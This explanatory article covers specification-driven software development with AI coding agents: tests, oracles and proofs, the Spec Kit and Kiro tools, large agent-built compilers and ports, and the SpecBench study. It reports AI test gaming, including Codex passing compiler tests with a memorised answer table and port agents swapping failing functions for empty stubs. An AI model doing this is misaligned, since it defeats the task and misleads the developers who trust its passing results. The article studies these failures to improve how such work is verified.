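# Specification-driven development when AI writes both the code and the specification

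## Intentions, specifications and tests

In specification-driven development, developers first write a specification of what a program must do, then produce code to fit it and check the code against it. The specification has authority over the code. The idea is old, but Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, attributes its revival to AI coding assistants, which turn a short request into plausible code but have to guess at whatever the request leaves out. If a developer types "Add photo sharing to my app", the assistant must pick the file formats, the size limits and the rules on who may see a photo. Writing those choices down beforehand removes the guessing. It also gives the developer something to check the result against, which matters more when the assistant is an agent, meaning an AI model that edits files, runs commands and repeats until it judges the task done.

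The method depends on distinguishing four things that people often conflate when they talk about software. The *intent* is what the people who want the software actually want it to do, whether or not they have written it down. The *specification* is a statement, in prose or formal logic, of what the program must do. The *implementation* is the code meant to satisfy the specification. A *test suite* is a finite set of inputs with checks on the program's output.

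*The Philosophy of Computer Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a telephone app as an example. The customers' intent is to stop annoying calls from call centres. A specification might require the app to keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every few days, and block incoming calls from those numbers. An implementation can meet this specification but fail the customers' intent by letting through a call centre that changed its number yesterday.

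The same entry adopts the philosopher Raymond Turner's view that a text is a specification when people give it "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If a program disagrees with its specification, the program is at fault, whereas a description that disagrees with the program has to be changed. The same sentence can be either. "The function returns the list in ascending order" is a specification if a programmer must repair a function that fails to do so, and a description if someone wrote it after reading the function. When people take such a description as the standard for the code, it becomes an *implementation-led specification*, which records what the code does, including its errors, rather than what anyone required.

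### What a specification rules out

A specification constrains behaviour only by ruling programs out. Of all the programs that someone could write for a task, let U be the set that the user would accept and S the set that satisfies the specification. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) frames the problem this way and defines a correct program as one in U. If S and U are the same, checking a program against the specification is as good as asking the user. They differ when the specification rejects correct programs, which are in U but not S, or accepts incorrect ones, which are in S but not U. A specification that accepts incorrect programs because it requires too little is a *weak specification*. Adding a requirement can only shrink S, so it may fix a weak specification, but it may also exclude correct programs.

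The literature uses inconsistent terms for these faults. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid implementation, and complete if it rejects the incorrect ones. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, reverse the two terms when describing checks on test results. They call a check sound if it accepts only correct behaviour, and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour.

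*Djinnlang* (2026), a paper on a programming language built around specifications, treats sorting a list of numbers as the standard example. If the specification is "the output is in ascending order", a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements out of order. Obvious fixes to the specification still allow other wrong programs.

| Requirement on the output | A wrong program that satisfies it | Its output for [3, 1, 3] |
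|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | Always returns an empty list | [] |
| Ascending order, same length as the input | Returns a zero for every element | [0, 0, 0] |
| Ascending order, same values as the input | Sorts, but drops repeats | [1, 3] |
| Ascending order, same elements as the input, each as often | None | (the only permitted output is [1, 3, 3]) |

The last row is the standard definition. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a function f as a sorting algorithm if, for every list l, f(l) is a permutation of l and is in increasing order. Writing "strictly ascending" instead would make the specification too strict. No permutation of [3, 1, 3] is strictly ascending, because 3 appears twice, so the specification would reject every correct sorting program. The standard definition also doesn't capture everything a user might want, such as speed.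 A program that tries every possible ordering until it reaches the sorted one satisfies the definition, but twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible orderings.

Tests and specifications have in practice accepted an empty list as a correct result. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by generating variants and breeding from those that pass the most tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg's repair passed by always returning an empty list. Human reviewers can miss the same flaw. Lahiri describes a specification that the model GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain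 no repeats. Experts had labelled it "strong", but an automated check later showed that an empty result always satisfies it.

### Tests and oracles

A test suite also works as a specification, but nearly always a weak one. Three tests for a sorting program might require that [3, 1, 2] give [1, 2, 3], [2, 2, 1] give [1, 2, 2], and [5, 4] give [4, 5]. A program that stores those three answers in a table and returns any other list unchanged would pass all three tests, and a longer table would pass a longer suite. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but never prove their absence. The Stanford entry explains that this is because testers run a program on finitely many inputs for a finite time, which is also why the table program can pass.

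In property-based testing, a tool runs the program on thousands of random inputs and checks each output against a rule instead of a fixed answer. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* recommends it as a step up from example tests and illustrates both with sorting. Its two example tests give the right answer for two particular lists, while its property test checks, for any list, that no element of the output is larger than the next one. But a program that always returns an empty list passes the property test on every input and fails both example tests. Testing many inputs does little to make up for a loose check on each output.

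In software testing, an *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is right. It may be a person, an expected value, a rule or a trusted program. Barr and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains it with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. If the function returns "false" for 1900, the oracle needs a source for the rule that century years are leap years only if they divide by 400 to decide whether that is correct. For most real programs, nobody knows the right answers in advance and working them out takes a lot of work, which is the "oracle problem". Barr and colleagues note that where no automatic source is adequate, the last resort is a person who knows what the software is for.

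Mughal and Bilal classify oracles by what could be cited to defend their verdicts: a written requirement, an independent program, a person's judgement, the existing code, or only what a language model absorbed in training. An oracle that takes its answers from the code can catch later changes, but it accepts any bug already there. If the leap-year function wrongly returns "true" for 1900 and a tool records that as the expected value, the test will pass until someone fixes the function, and then it will fail. In just over half of the 83 studies of language-model oracles in their review, the oracle reaches a verdict without a specification. Mughal and Bilal rank the sources by trustworthiness using a conceptual argument, not measurements of how often each kind of oracle errs.

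### What a proof guarantees

A proof can cover all inputs at once if the specification is in a form that logic can handle. Such a specification usually consists of a *precondition*, which states what must hold before the program runs, and a *postcondition*, which states what must hold when it finishes. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if P is true before program Q starts, R is true when Q completes. For sorting, P could be "the input is a list of numbers" and R could be the last row of the table above. *Formal verification* is a machine-checked proof that an implementation satisfies a formal specification for every allowed input. The precondition determines which inputs are allowed. If it is "the input is already in order", a program that returns its input unchanged is a provably correct sort.

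Hoare's own example shows how much a valid proof can leave open. His program divides x by y through repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x, subtracts y until r is smaller than y, and counts the subtractions in q. Hoare proved, with no precondition, that when the program finishes, x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. He called this a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness. If y is zero, the program subtracts zero forever, but the theorem still holds because the notation covers only runs that finish. A program that overwrites x with 0 and y with 1, then sets q and r to 0, also satisfies the postcondition without dividing anything. Hoare added that the guarantee applies to the running program only if the compiler and the hardware conform to the axioms used in the proof.

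AI has greatly reduced the effort of writing proofs. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a system around an off-the-shelf model that writes proofs in the language Lean. It settled all 189 tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of verified programming, by proof or refutation. On a harder set, which the team generated from competitive programming problems, it proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements with a limit of 30 minutes each. The programs in the harder set were originally in the language Rust, and the proofs concern their Lean translations. The team compared the outputs of the two versions on test inputs to show that they behave alike. According to the paper, an accepted proof depends on the exact statement proved, the permitted axioms and Lean's kernel, the component that checks proofs. The kernel cannot check whether that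 statement expresses what anyone wanted.

### From contracts to specification gaming

Programmers had ways of writing the check first long before language models. Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, described preconditions and postconditions as the terms of a contract between a piece of code and its caller, and the programming language Eiffel let programmers include them in every routine. Meyer compares this to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer supplies a parcel of at most 5 kg and pays 100 francs, and the courier delivers it within four hours but has no obligation if the parcel is too heavy. If a programmer leaves out the postcondition, Eiffel treats it as "true", which any outcome satisfies. This is a *vacuous specification*, the extreme case of a weak one.

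Test-driven development took shape soon afterwards. The programmer Kent Beck says he rediscovered it between 1994 and October 1995. In the method Beck describes in *Canon TDD*, the programmer lists the cases the new behaviour should cover, turns one of them into a runnable test, changes the code until that test and all earlier ones pass, tidies the design if necessary, and goes on to the next case. Beck warns against copying the value the program computed into the test as its expected value. This "defeats double checking", since the benefit comes from working out the answer separately from the code.

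Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, has encountered the same problem. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that satisfies an objective as written but misses its purpose. They had collected around 60 examples. In one, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a less capable learning algorithm might never find such a solution, so specifications have to improve as AI systems become more capable.

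Economists and policy researchers know a version of this as Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) cites the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the familiar wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind the law. The closest to the sorting example is the "extremal" one, in which a measure follows the goal well under weak optimisation but diverges from it, perhaps without warning, once optimisation is strong enough to reach unfamiliar cases. Ordered output is decent evidence that a human programmer's sort works, because hardly anyone trying to sort a list would return nothing, but it was poor evidence about GenProg, which kept any variant that passed.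 Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show mathematically that the damage depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed, particularly on how common very large gaps are.

### Who writes each document

In these stories people wrote the objective and a machine looked for something to satisfy it. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers commonly assume the machine's actions cannot affect the objective. That assumption failed in another experiment that Lehman and colleagues recount, in which the scoring code compared each evolved program's output with correct answers in text files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to it and all the other programs.

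A model may write the specification as part of its job. Piskala describes "self-spec" methods, in which a model drafts a specification from a short prompt, people review and refine it, and the same model or another one writes code to match. The review is then the human check. A model can write the tests as well. The meaning of a pass therefore depends on who wrote the specification, the tests and the code, and what each of them was working from. If a person wrote down what they wanted and a model wrote the code, a pass is evidence that the code does what the person asked for, whereas if one model wrote everything, it is evidence that the specification, tests and code agree with one another.

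When a model writes the code, the tests and the specification, all three may agree on a misreading of the user's request. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], that could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. If the model chooses the first reading, it can write code that keeps one copy, tests that expect [1, 2, 3, 4], and a postcondition that a prover verifies for every possible list. A user who wanted [1, 3, 4] then has a verified program that does the wrong thing. Comparing the code, tests and postcondition with one another will not expose the error because, as Lahiri argues, the user is the only oracle for a specification.

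## How AI agents build software from a human-written specification

If only the user can judge whether a specification is correct, the user has to see it before an agent builds from it. Current tools do this through a series of documents, with a review after each one. Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit from GitHub, and Kiro, a code editor from Amazon, take developers through nearly the same steps.

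A developer using Spec Kit starts with a short description of what to build and why. According to GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the agent expands this into a detailed specification covering who will use the software, what problem it solves for them and what would count as success. The developer checks the specification and then states the technical constraints, such as the programming language or an older system that the new code must work with. The agent uses these to write a plan, then breaks the specification and plan into tasks small enough to build and test separately, such as "create a user registration endpoint that validates email format" rather than "build authentication". The agent then writes the code task by task, and the developer reviews each change.

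Kiro produces three documents, for requirements, design and tasks. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes trying it in September 2025 in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development* (2025). Kiro's requirements are user stories with acceptance criteria written as "given, when, then". For a login page, one criterion might be "given a registered user, when they enter the wrong password, then the page refuses entry". The topics in her design document included data models, error handling and a testing strategy. Each task refers to the numbered requirements it serves, and the developer can run the tasks one at a time and look at the changes.

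| Step | What the agent produces | What the developer supplies | Who or what accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Specification (Spec Kit) or requirements document (Kiro) | A short description of the goal | The developer |
| Plan | Technical plan (Spec Kit) or design document (Kiro) | Technical constraints | The developer |
| Tasks | A list of small tasks | Corrections | The developer |
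| Code, test run and repair | Successive versions of the code for one task | A review of the resulting change | The tests, then the developer |

The agent drafts every document in both workflows, so the specification is human-written only in the sense that a person requested, corrected and approved it. GitHub tells developers to verify as well as steer, by asking whether the specification captures what they want and whether the AI missed any edge cases. Spec Kit also puts checklists into its files, but Böckeler notes that an AI model interprets them, so there is no guarantee that the agent will follow them. She found the files so repetitive that she would rather have reviewed code, and other developers may not read them closely.

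The last row of the table describes a loop that can run without supervision. The agent writes code for a task and runs the tests. If a test fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the code and runs the tests again. During this loop, the agent relies on the tests instead of the developer's judgement. Doug Turnbull, a software engineer, argued in March 2026 that tests have therefore become the real source code, from which agents "compile" a program. In his view, an agent gets something wrong because the developer left out a test. But *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (Alenezi, 2026) describes a version of the method in which both the code and the tests come from the specification, so a requirement missing from the specification is likely to be missing from the tests as well.

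### How long a specification stays in force

Böckeler separates three kinds of specification-driven development by what happens to the specification once the code exists. In *spec-first* development, a team writes a specification for a task and may then discard it. In *spec-anchored* development, the team keeps the specification and updates it whenever the feature changes. In *spec-as-source* development, people edit only the specification. Böckeler judged Kiro to be mostly spec-first. GitHub calls Spec Kit's specifications "living" documents, but she thought they were spec-first too. The tool created a separate branch of the project for each specification, which suggested that it lasted only as long as a change request. A third tool, Tessl, then in private beta, was experimenting with spec-as-source. Its generated files included a comment telling people not to edit them.

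An omission in the specification causes more lasting trouble under spec-as-source than under spec-first. Under spec-first, a developer who notices a problem later can fix the code and forget the specification. Under spec-as-source, the gap remains every time someone regenerates the code, and the agent may fill it differently each time. Böckeler generated code repeatedly from one Tessl specification and got varying results, so she kept making the specification more precise to get the same behaviour again. This reminded her of model-driven development, an earlier attempt to generate business software from formal models. It never caught on, but tools could help authors make the models complete and consistent because the models had a fixed structure, which specifications in ordinary prose lack.

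Tessl could also write a specification from an existing JavaScript file. Unless someone compares that specification with what users need, it is implementation-led and describes what the code does, including any bugs.

More documents don't necessarily give developers more control over the agent. When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it wrote four user stories with 16 acceptance criteria. On another task, Spec Kit's agent took notes on the existing code, then treated those notes as a request for new code and duplicated classes that were already there. Alenezi, who favours specification-driven development for large organisations, accepts that writing and maintaining specifications isn't worth the effort on simpler projects.

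### A C compiler built against borrowed tests

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tried a project with far less human review and a far shorter specification. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how he set 16 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, to write a C compiler in the language Rust. A C compiler translates C programs into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini asked for one written from scratch that was compatible with GCC, an established C compiler, and that could compile the Linux kernel and support several kinds of processor. He fixed a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents.

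Each agent worked in an endless loop, with no agent in charge. It chose a task, claimed it by writing a small text file, changed its own copy of the code, merged the result with the other agents' work and released the claim. Each new session began with no memory of the last, so the agents had to keep progress notes for later sessions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler without internet access, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families, compile large programs such as the database SQLite, and pass 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including one of GCC's own.

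Because the specification contained so little detail, the tests had to define most of what a correct compiler does. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He looked for good existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs with the new compiler, and added tests when he saw the agents repeating a mistake. Near the end, the agents kept breaking old features while adding new ones, so he introduced an automatic check on every change and stricter rules against merging code that broke something.

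This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. The Linux kernel was a single enormous test, so all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. His new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. If it failed, the test program could hand some of those files back to GCC to narrow down which ones caused the failure. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took a further search. Nobody had to write down the correct machine code for a kernel file, since GCC could already produce it.

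The compiler still has large gaps. It fails on some projects, and its output runs less efficiently than GCC's, even when all of GCC's optimisations are turned off. Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. On x86 processors, Linux starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and its start-up code must fit within 32 kilobytes. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checked only whether Linux started would not detect the substitution. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and fixes often broke things that had worked.

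Carlini says the verifier must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". The agents worked by making failing tests pass, so the 99% is at least partly a score on *visible tests*, which an agent can run while it works. Only *held-out tests*, which people keep from the agent for later measurement, can show how far the result carries over to other programs. Carlini also warns that it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done.

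### Porting programs that already work

Software engineers have long regarded rewriting a working program as a mistake. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls that in a 2000 essay Joel Spolsky called it the worst strategic error a software company could make. The article lists recent rewrites at Shopify, X, Discord and elsewhere, and argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting by making code cheap to produce. A port, which is a rewrite in a new language, also starts with most of its specification settled, because the new program should do what the old one does.

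Bun is a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs, originally written in Zig. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to get rid of recurring memory errors, many of which Rust's compiler would reject. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port Bun's 535,496 lines of code to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

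Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude recorded the answers in a porting guide. He then tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. One agent translated each file, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers worked in separate sessions and did not see the first agent's reasoning, because Sumner thought that an agent that had written code was biased towards getting it accepted. At the peak, about 64 agents were running at once. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

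Bun already had a large test suite written in TypeScript, which could run against both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, its 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the port only when the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed that the tests were running, and reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. The Zig code served as a second reference, since reviewers could compare a translated file with the original.

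The port nevertheless introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did, all of which the team has since fixed. Several came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. In one, a function call sat inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig ran the call in every version of the program, but the Rust assertion is left out of the version that users receive, along with the call inside it, which broke live reloading of web pages in some projects. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code had 2,048, and no test depended on the number. The change cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached the lower limit and crashed, partly because the agents had also copied an indexing error from the Zig code.

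The test suite could also be too strict. One test gave Bun a data file nested 25,000 levels deep and required an error message, which turned a limit of the old program into a requirement. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

The port is nevertheless widely used. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June, and Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of the tool.

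GitHub took a more gradual route when it ported its Copilot agent runtime, the software that runs Copilot's sessions and calls its models and tools, from TypeScript to Rust. The new runtime has more than 800,000 lines of Rust. In GitHub's account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, published in September, Stephen Toub (2026) argues that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, says the port took about 14.5 weeks and the agents cost roughly $120,000. GitHub had advertised the port as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents", but Jovanović points out that Toub's teammates built parts of it and reviewed the code.

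InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team connected new Rust components to the existing program step by step and kept releasing new versions throughout. The TypeScript runtime, which customers were already using, served as the reference for how the new code should behave. Automated tests and human reviewers checked the changes, which arrived in 128 batches. If those batches carried all the new code, they averaged more than 6,000 lines each, much larger than the small changes that GitHub recommends to users of Spec Kit. Jovanović observes that no human read all of the new code.

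Smaller ports follow the same pattern. *A line-by-line translation of the OCaml runtime from C to Rust* judged the result by the OCaml project's own unmodified test suite. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that makes the process routine. The agent reads the old program and extracts rules for its behaviour, with references to the lines they came from. A person approves the plan, and after the rewrite the tool runs the old and new programs on identical inputs and compares the results. This comparison accepts the old program's bugs as correct, as does any test that takes its expected answers from existing code.

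### An oracle that came first

The compiler and the ports all had a standard for correct behaviour that predated the new code. Carlini had GCC and other people's test suites, Sumner had Bun's tests and its Zig source, and GitHub had a runtime in daily use. People made most of these, but human authorship may matter less than independence from the new code. Bun's first version predates coding models, but a model could have written some of its later tests, or parts of Copilot's TypeScript. These would still have been usable as a reference, because they were independent of the Rust code that the agents were writing.

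These cases cannot prove that the projects succeeded because they had an independent oracle. People who finish a project are more likely to write about it, and the three main accounts come from employees of companies that sell coding agents. None of these employees ran the same project without its oracle for comparison. The closest thing to such a test came when Carlini's agents got stuck on the kernel. The agents and the goal stayed the same, and progress resumed once GCC was available to check individual files. Even there, part of the benefit was that 16 agents could work on different bugs.

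An oracle is not enough without a capable model. Carlini had given earlier Claude 4 models the same compiler project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Skilled people also shaped each result. Carlini kept improving the tests, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions when something went wrong.

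Most new software has no older version to imitate. GitHub recommends Spec Kit for new applications and new features as well as for replacing old systems. When adding a feature, developers can use a reference program to check that existing functions still work, but not to determine how the new feature should behave. The specification has to define that behavior, and anything nobody thought to include is left undefined.

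### What agents do with unstated requirements

An agent that meets a gap in its instructions usually fills it and carries on. Often the developer would want this. Turnbull notes that nobody needs to explain to a model how an ordinary login screen works, and that its default choices suffice until the developer cares about a particular detail. But the agent's choices can also defeat the purpose of the request. At one stage of the Bun port, Sumner told the agents to get all the components to compile, and they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing.

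*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that measured how much it helps to write such details down. The 72 participants had all taken courses in requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what software must do. Each received one of two short Python tasks. One required a function that suggests meeting times within "typical working hours" that avoid existing appointments. The other required a function that decides whether the available resources can satisfy a set of requests. Both descriptions deliberately left out details, such as when typical working hours begin.

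Onagh and Nayebi divided the participants into three groups of 24, balanced by their experience with Python and AI tools. One group could prompt ChatGPT-4o immediately. Another first had to fill in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The third group had to fill in a longer template, which also covered invariants (properties that must always hold), forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for choosing between equally valid answers. Everyone wrote at least five tests and confirmed that their code passed them. The researchers then ran 33 held-out tests on each program.

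| | No written specification | Short template | Full template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average failures out of 33 | 21.54 | 19.67 | 11.38 |
| Programs that passed all 33 | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Failure rate on tests of invariants | 92.71% | 85.42% | 31.46% |
| Failure rate on tests for unsupported assumptions | 58.33% | 49.54% | 23.61% |
| Failure rate on tests of edge cases | 48.15% | 47.92% | 31.02% |

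The short template reduced failures by 8.7%, and the full one by 47.2%. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the number and length of prompts, so it was not simply due to more prompting. Even so, programs from the full-template group failed about a third of the held-out tests, after passing every test that the participants had chosen themselves.

The size of the effect is less certain than those percentages suggest. A simple comparison showed a clear difference between the groups, but the full template's advantage was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the task and correcting for multiple comparisons. The held-out tests also included rules the researchers considered plausible for each task, so a participant could fail by making a different reasonable choice. The full template asked about the same kinds of requirement the tests covered, which would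 have steered participants towards the researchers' choices. Filling it in took thought as well as writing, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. ChatGPT-4o is also far weaker than the models used for the 2026 ports. A stronger model might guess better, but it would still have to guess unstated details such as when someone's working day begins.

Part of the problem was that participants left many of their written requirements out of their ChatGPT prompts. They mentioned only 45% of the items in their short templates and 60% of those in the full ones. Participants who included more had fewer failures on average (14.06 against 19.46), although this difference was not statistically significant either.

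Onagh and Nayebi then added a requirement to each task. For the meeting planner, the new requirement was that no Friday meeting could start after 15:00. Eight of the 72 revised programs failed at least one test they had previously passed, and four of those eight came from the full-template group. These numbers are too small to show whether detailed specifications make changes riskier. Before the change, people without a written specification overestimated their program's score on the held-out tests by about 23 percentage points, while those with the full template, whose programs were better, underestimated theirs by about 22.

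## How code can pass its tests without the intended behaviour

Many of the held-out tests in Onagh and Nayebi's experiment covered details that nobody had given the participants, so the experiment doesn't measure how well agents do with a complete specification. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in May, was designed to rule out missing requirements as an explanation for failures on held-out tests. It gives an agent a specification that is meant to cover everything the held-out tests require, then compares the agent's scores on visible and held-out tests.

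### One specification, two test suites

SpecBench has 30 tasks. The smallest is a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines in the reference solution, and the largest is an operating system kernel, with about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives the specification, starter code with empty functions, and the visible tests.

Most visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For example, one task is to build a database that answers SQL queries. Its visible tests check separately that the database can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, but a held-out test may require all three in one query. According to Zhao and colleagues, the held-out tests add no new requirements, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests.

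They measure the difference by subtraction:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

The paper uses the term "reward hacking gap" for the difference between a program's pass rates on visible and held-out tests. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 35 percentage points. Most of the failures behind the gap are not cheating, although the name suggests they are.

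The experiments took about 2,000 runs and used three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool that the team ran with several other companies' models. An outer search program repeatedly prompted the agent for a new version of the code and selected which earlier version to build on. Nearly every combination of agent and search method ended with a visible score close to the maximum, but the held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, had gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points between the two scores under all three search methods.

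### Memorised answers

The crudest way to pass a finite test suite is to store its answers, as Codex did on the C compiler task. It ran the C programs from the visible tests through the copy of GCC on its machine and recorded what each one printed. Its own "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of those outputs. Given a C program, this compiler computed a hash (a short code derived from the program's text), looked it up in the table, and produced assembly code that printed the stored output. If a test program added 2 and 2 and printed the sum, the compiled version would print "4" without adding anything. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

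Carlini's agents used GCC to find mistakes in their compiler. Codex used it to avoid writing one.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. But AIDE, the search method, favours the version with the highest score on the visible tests, so it selected the table. Only the compiler would have been any use to someone who wanted to compile C programs.

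Memorisation is easy to expose by running any program outside the visible suite. Even adding a space to one of the test programs would normally change its hash, and the table would have no entry for it.

### Features that work only on their own

The most common failure in SpecBench resembles an ordinary programming mistake, in which features work separately but fail when combined. On the SQL task, agents often wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and each piece passed its own tests. But a held-out query that joined employees to their departments, grouped them by department and kept only some of the groups would fail, because the grouping code could not find the columns from the join. The pieces had no shared record of which tables, columns and temporary names existed at each stage of a query. One database built this way passed 100% of the visible tests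 and 35% of the held-out tests.

Zhao and colleagues don't think this is deliberate. An agent working through a list of failing tests can fix each one locally without ever needing the shared design that real queries depend on.

The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of features. A program with 20 features needs 20 tests to cover each one separately, but it has 190 pairs of features and 1,140 groups of three. Zhao and colleagues use this reasoning to explain their best-known result, that the gap grows with the size of the program. Their abstract gives the increase as 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 and specifies that this is the increase in the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, so the gap in a typical run may grow at a different rate. The largest gap was 21 points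 among tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points among tasks of over 25,000 lines.

Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), and the visible tests also cover the larger programs less thoroughly. The short tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or one test for every 96 lines, while the long ones average 45,600 lines and 54 visible tests, or one for every 840 or so. The time limits didn't grow in proportion to code size either. Each step had ten minutes, or twenty for compilers, and a whole search typically took two to four hours. Some of the growth in the gap may therefore come from thinner testing and rushed work, and a team that wrote more tests for a larger program might see less of it.

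Stronger models, as ranked by their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps. Weaker models matched them on the visible tests but fell well behind on the held-out tests. A team that switched to a cheaper, weaker model could therefore get a worse program with no change in its test report. No model closed the gap entirely. The study's main models, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, have since had several successors, so today's gaps may well be smaller.

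### Behaviour that no test exercises

Sometimes the tests miss an entire kind of behaviour. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 731 tasks from a widely used benchmark in which agents change existing software. One task was to add a cache, which stores results for reuse. The tests covered only what happens when the cache encounters an error, so a cache that stores nothing and reports every lookup as a miss would pass.

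A test can also fail to detect a missing feature if the feature doesn't affect the output. The compiler that Carlini's agents wrote contains code for common subexpression elimination, an optimisation that avoids calculating the same thing twice. Derek Jones, who has written industrial compilers, examined the machine code the compiler generated for a few tests and reports in Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) that the optimisation never happens. The compiled programs still print the right answers, so a test suite that compares outputs would still pass.

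Zhao and colleagues found a larger omission when they ran the same compiler on their C compiler task. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests (45 of 46) and 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests. That gap of 14.5 points compares with a median of 55 points among AIDE's own runs on this task. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. Claude's compiler accepted a call with three arguments to a function that takes two, a "break" statement outside any loop, and a line that stored the text "hello" in a variable meant for a decimal number. It passed more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined several features.

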